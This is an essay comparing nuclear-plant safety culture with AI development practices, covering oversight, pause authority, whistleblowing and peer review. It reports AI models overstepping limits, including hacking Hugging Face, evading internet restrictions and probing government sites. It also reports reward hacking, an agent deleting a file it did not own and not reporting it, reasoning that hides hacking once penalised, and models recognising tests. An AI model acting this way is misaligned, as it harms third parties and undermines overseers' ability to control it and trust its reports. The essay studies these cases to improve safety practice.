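Google also had a comparable run with the "thought visibility" removed, presumably so that the penalty could not affect the reasoning. In that run, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, although it is one comparison between small runs. Dragan and Popa cited the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

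Applying the nuclear questions to this run is only an illustration. Google analysed an existing run, and there is no sign that anyone there used INSAG's list. It's also easier to think of the right question after seeing the answer. Still, an engineer could have asked this one beforehand, because they only needed to know what the penalty acted on and what the monitor read.

### Does the habit fit the work?

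David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, wants AI developers to have a safety culture but sees several obstacles. People pay attention to a danger when they meet it regularly or when it could hurt them personally. Most of the AI risks he worries about are rare, lie in the future, or affect people other than those responsible. He also argues that safety cultures usually rely on routines, such as checklists and drills, for dangers that already exist. Few AI risks suit such routines, so staff have few ways to form safety habits. People in AI also disagree about what the risks are.

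The first objection is weaker than it seems, because reactor meltdowns are also rare and much of their harm falls on people outside the plant. Nuclear workers stay in practice by questioning leaks, odd readings and procedures that don't quite work, and AI developers have plenty of small faults to question too. For example, the shortcuts in Google's run were already happening, and staff could count them. A team could routinely compare what a model writes with what it does whenever either suddenly improves.

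This works only for dangers that give some warning on a small scale. If a model's first serious misuse is also a catastrophe, staff will have had no minor cases to practise on. For such risks, Manheim suggests anticipating problems through formal risk analysis, audits and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Kroll and colleagues describe another technique, the premortem. A team assumes its project has failed and lists the reasons, which makes it acceptable to voice doubts people would otherwise keep to themselves.

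INSAG expected people to question more deliberately when a task was new, so AI development, which lacks routines and keeps changing, needs the questions more than a settled field does. But INSAG also wanted written procedures for important new tasks, and there may not yet be anyone in AI development who knows enough to write them.

The question of whether a team has the necessary knowledge is the hardest to carry over to AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to make a positive case that their plans are safe before training begins, which is close to INPO's conservative bias. If that required fully understanding how the finished model will behave, nobody could train one. A narrower requirement could work. For a small experiment on an isolated computer, a team would need to know that it can contain the result. For a large run, it would need much better grounds for predicting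 what the model will be able to do.

Anomalies are harder to identify in AI research than in a reactor, where operators know roughly what each instrument should read. Researchers often run an experiment because they don't know what will happen. If every surprise stopped work, staff would soon ignore the stops, a form of the alarm fatigue that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about. The best remedy is probably for the team to write down, before a run or test, what it expects and which results would make it stop. The NRC's assessors already look for abort criteria of this kind when they watch nuclear workers prepare for a job.

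The comparison still has some use despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics of such lessons point out that AI has far more uses, is harder to detect and is developing quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That seems right here. The same questions apply quite well to AI development, though AI companies can't rely on the answers the nuclear industry already has.

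### When questions become a ritual

A practice that fits badly can do harm if people keep performing it. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture as something to install, like an operating system. They argue that a culture grows out of an organisation's history, its norms and who holds power in it, and that it affects which safety actions people see as legitimate. A company does not acquire the questioning habit by copying the nuclear questions onto a form.

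They cite experiments in which devil's advocates, people whom a group appoints to disagree, had limited effect when their dissent wasn't authentic or the other members saw it as a procedural exercise. They are similarly wary of paperwork about datasets and models, which can help people work through a decision but can also become one of the "expensive but meaningless rituals" that the accounting scholar Michael Power described. The table above could easily become such a ritual if a team filled in all 33 answers the evening before a release and changed nothing.

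Kroll and colleagues disagree sharply with Hendrycks and colleagues about what AI developers should worry about. They reject the focus on hypothetical future systems because, in their view, it distracts from how risks arise in real organisations. Yet both groups look to organisations that run hazardous technology reliably, and both want people to treat small irregularities as information. Their agreement makes this advice more credible, since it does not depend on any particular view of how dangerous AI will become.

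Kroll and colleagues also mention a routine that works. Large technology companies keep their websites and services running through site reliability engineering, in which staff agree beforehand how much downtime is acceptable and can delay new features if a service exceeds that limit. Engineers also rehearse failures and review real ones to learn from them. This is good evidence that software people can form safety habits. But outages are frequent, obvious and easy to measure, and they immediately cost the company money. Manheim's objection was about harms with none of these features, so the success of reliability engineering does not answer it.

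AI agents are models that carry out long tasks largely on their own, so developers must also decide who will ask the questions. Google's report finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated while humans remain involved, but their involvement may not be enough. Kroll and colleagues argue that people make poor backups for automation, because someone who is not in active control grows complacent and loses track of what is happening. Developers cannot count on the agent to report problems either. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the AI safety firm Gray Swan in which the rate of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% for one OpenAI model to 62.8% for one of Google's. In one example, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Asking INSAG's question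 about other people's responsibilities would have caught this, and a developer could instruct agents to answer all eleven questions before they start. But given what happened in Google's training run, nobody should accept an agent's written answers without also checking what it did.

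## What an AI company needs for questions to change decisions

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI because he thought it was moving too fast to take enough care, as he explained in an essay for *The Atlantic*. He had worked there for three and a half years, and his job was more or less to ask what could go wrong. He led transparency work on the safety team. He also led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

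Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He was criticizing iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI systems in steps and correcting the problems that use reveals. A company that finds faults this way is bound to have periodic failures, which grow as the models become more capable. Robinson cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board and saw a real risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If Christiano is right, developers may not get a second attempt, so they have to get things nearly right the first time.

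Robinson's evidence came from that summer. An unreleased OpenAI model had hacked into Hugging Face, an AI start-up, without anyone at OpenAI knowing. OpenAI tightened its controls, but another model, still in training, then got round the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down as its designers had intended. According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert before somebody stopped it by hand.

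A former OpenAI safety leader wanted AI developers to run more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026). He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or running a reactor. He also wanted a new science of alignment, meaning ways to make models choose safely even when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger systems. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he did not think rules and new laws would be enough, because he saw the problem as one of culture.

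An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of this reply addresses the complaint about safeguards. Only the last part is about pace, and it depends on OpenAI's own judgement of what it can manage.

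### The case for learning from use

There is a good argument for iterative deployment. Testers can't foresee everything that millions of users will try, so a developer that releases weaker models first can find faults while they do little harm. A company that releases nothing until it seems perfect may end up releasing a far more powerful model with no experience of how people use it. The pseudonymous commentator roon called iterative deployment a huge success in reply to one of Robinson's supporters. Nuclear plants also learn from use, since INPO collects fault reports from operating plants and passes the lessons to the others.

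Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works at OpenAI, compared AI's last few years to aviation going straight from the Wright brothers to carrying billions of passengers. He said aviation's safety lessons came from serious accidents, but the industry developed slowly enough to learn them, and AI does not have that much time. His comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI developers could simply look up the answers, but it is a poor defence of trial and error because it implies that developers may make the next error before anyone has learned from the last one. Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI in July after nearly nine years, thought Robinson's central criticism was right, and that practices adequate a year earlier no longer prevented serious accidents.

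Learning from use works when failures happen after release and are both small and reversible. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so even a very cautious release schedule would not have contained it. Questions have to change decisions earlier, during training and testing, and that requires people who can stop the work.

### Authority to stop

A nuclear plant's licence backs up its operators' authority to put the plant in a safe condition. If certain safety equipment is out of service, staff have a fixed time to restore it. If they fail, they must shut the reactor down, so the decision doesn't depend on anyone's courage or ability to persuade a manager.

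OpenAI's leaders have shown that they can halt training or a launch for safety reasons. In September 2026 they paused training of the company's latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the second pause in three months. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources to safety. It then shelved the launch of a new model that had failed its safety tests. These decisions were costly, but both pauses came after something had already gone wrong.

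Three days after the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that would require a decision beforehand. They call for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by rewards and penalties). Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this goal an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

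Under OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 describes them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each safety case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan ready to halt every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines a safety case, such as a new security hole.

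This is close to INPO's conservative bias, because the people who want to continue have to persuade every reviewer. The automatic pause would also help with the kind of failure Robinson described. But a tired engineer can acknowledge an alert without resolving it, and then the timer no longer protects anyone. The nuclear rule is better here because it requires staff to restore the equipment, not just notice that it is broken. The vetoes also belong to executives, who may be asleep when a reading looks wrong, so the engineer on watch needs the smaller power to pause first and explain afterwards. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

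### Protection for people who raise concerns

US law bars nuclear employers from punishing workers who raise safety concerns. A worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor, and the NRC can separately penalise the plant's owner. Workers can also take a concern directly to the NRC without their manager's permission.

California gave some AI workers similar protection in SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models. It bars developers from retaliating against a covered employee who reports, with reasonable cause, a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law itself. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with senior officers and directors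 every quarter. The law thus provides the kind of appeal route INSAG asked about, for cases where the first level of notification fails.

However, the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains training code may be the first to see an anomaly and still not be covered. Nuclear regulators expect everyone to question things, but a law that protects only safety staff gives everyone else a reason to be careful about speaking up. The threshold is also high, since most useful questions are about an odd reading or an untested assumption that nobody could yet call a catastrophic risk.

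The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) covers these earlier stages better. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. In its examples of such a culture, staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models), say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and use internal reporting channels that lead to action. The company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone who informs the authorities. These are good indicators, but they are only examples, and signing the code is voluntary.

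*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that 12 companies had published by late 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern that process, including whether they have a strong risk culture and a culture of speaking up. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already in the 12 frameworks would have scored only 52%.

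Low scores mean that companies had committed to little in writing, but they don't show how staff behave. A small team may argue freely without a policy, and staff at a company with an excellent policy may never use its hotline. Published text is even less direct evidence of behavior than the staff surveys that Schein distrusted, because nobody asks the staff anything. However, an outsider can score it without permission and later hold the company to what it wrote.

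Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. That differs from raising a concern, and a developer does need to protect its secrets. But Achiam objected that OpenAI had not explained what kind of information was involved, which he thought essential to judging whether such a damaging step was justified. If colleagues can't tell what they may share either, the cautious choice is to share less, including with people who might recognise a danger. OpenAI's new guidelines could help because they let employees request a misbehaving model's original records through a set channel during an investigation.

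### Rewards that do not punish delay

INSAG wanted nuclear managers to reward more than output, but nuclear power has not solved this problem either. A reactor earns money only while it runs. In late 2001 the NRC wanted Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracked nozzles. The owner asked for more time, and the two sides settled on February 2002. After the reactor shut down, workers discovered the hole in its lid. The NRC's inspector general later found that a desire to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision to allow the delay.

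AI developers have at least as strong a reason to keep going, because a delayed model may lose customers to a rival within weeks. Many employees also own shares or options, which gain value when the company does. Some readers dismissed Robinson's essay on these grounds and wanted everyone who resigns in protest to disclose how much stock they have sold. The request is reasonable, but stock sales have no bearing on whether an alarm failed to stop a training run. The same suspicion applies more strongly to people who stay, since their wealth may depend on the next launch.

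OpenAI's guidelines make the senior leader in charge of a run answerable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. This is a sensible start, but a leader whose rating suffers after an incident has a reason to classify it as minor. The EU code has the better aim of giving the people who assess risk enough independence and the right incentives to judge it without bias. A company could pay them the same whether or not a launch goes ahead. It could also record delays that turned out to be unnecessary and check a year later what happened to the people who asked for them.

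### Challenge from outside

OpenAI wants a member of another team to attack each safety case in a written dissent report, to which the training team must respond. That may help if the dissenter has time and access. But an appointed critic easily becomes a formality, as Kroll and colleagues warned. The critic also still works for the company, and Robinson himself thought the push for safety would have to come from outside.

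The NRC stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, where they can walk into the control room and look at records. AI developers, by contrast, mostly invite their outside questioners and decide what to show them.

A good example is METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

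METR gave a good example of the questioning attitude when it asked why the risk was low, where a complacent reviewer would have simply agreed that it was. The answer matters because a safety margin that depends on models being weak shrinks as they improve.

The public could not see all of the evidence. Examples that appeared only in the unpublished version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A month later, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR still depends on being invited. Testers may also have too little time. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found that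 the model's good behaviour proved little either way, because the testing period was too short and the model recognised tests too often.

### How INPO gives its reviews force

INPO's peer reviews address several of these problems. Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other plants to each American nuclear plant. The team spends about two weeks watching work, interviewing staff and comparing what it sees with the industry's best practice. An operator from another company knows which shortcuts are tempting and which excuses are plausible, because he has probably encountered them at his own plant. The team reports its findings to the plant's managers and the owner's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 to 5.

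INPO keeps the results confidential, which encourages frankness but would normally let a company ignore them. *Deep Water* (2011), the US commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, discusses whether the oil industry should copy INPO's approach and describes three pressures that counter this problem. Chief executives learn each other's ratings at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know its rating. The industry's shared insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. If a plant still doesn't improve, the NRC can close it.

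The regulator probably matters most. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose management INPO had criticised for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner's board acted only after the shutdown, when INPO sent it a scathing letter, and the company's top two executives soon left.

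### An INPO for AI

Simpson, Ortega and Trager proposed an AI counterpart to INPO in 2025, as did Akhil Bhardwaj in October 2026. If it followed INPO's model, people who have conducted large training runs would visit another developer, watch a release decision, and ask why nobody had followed up an odd result. They would understand the work far better than most government inspectors, and could share a lesson from one company's near miss with the other companies without publishing it.

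Competition is the obvious obstacle to an AI version of INPO. When the American utilities founded INPO, most sold electricity in their own territories and lost nothing by showing each other how they ran a pump. AI developers sell to the same customers, and how they train a model is among their most valuable secrets. If Anthropic would not let the public see METR's evidence because rivals might learn from it, it is unlikely to welcome a review team from OpenAI. An AI body would therefore need permanent reviewers, perhaps including former employees, who do not return to a competitor. But it would lose some of the current, practical knowledge that makes INPO's visiting peers useful.

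After Three Mile Island, the utilities also shared a fear that another accident anywhere could close all of them. AI developers have begun to feel something similar. Condon describes lawmakers and experts pressing the whole industry to slow down after OpenAI's incidents. But AI developers can also gain customers from a rival's accident. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has argued that a developer that holds back alone may lose ground. It proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further, but did not settle where the first threshold should be or how anyone would pass it.

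Every established American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, but in 2026 some nuclear start-ups were reluctant to join. Peer pressure has little effect on companies that stay out, and the start-ups have the least operating experience. An AI body would have the same difficulty with new developers and with those abroad. It would also lack INPO's other two sources of force, unless insurers or governments made something valuable, such as insurance or large contracts, depend on its reviews.

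The American government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed commitments with President Trump, who had said days earlier that the US would not be "putting on brakes". In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

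The commitments add deadlines and commit six competitors to outside scrutiny at the same time, which reduces the disadvantage to any one of them. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has less freedom than an NRC inspector. Much will depend on what the auditors may ask to see. If they only check that a safety team exists and has a written procedure, every company will pass. They would learn more by borrowing from the NRC's interviews and asking each developer which training run an employee last stopped because of a doubt, how long stopping it took, and how the company treated that employee afterwards.
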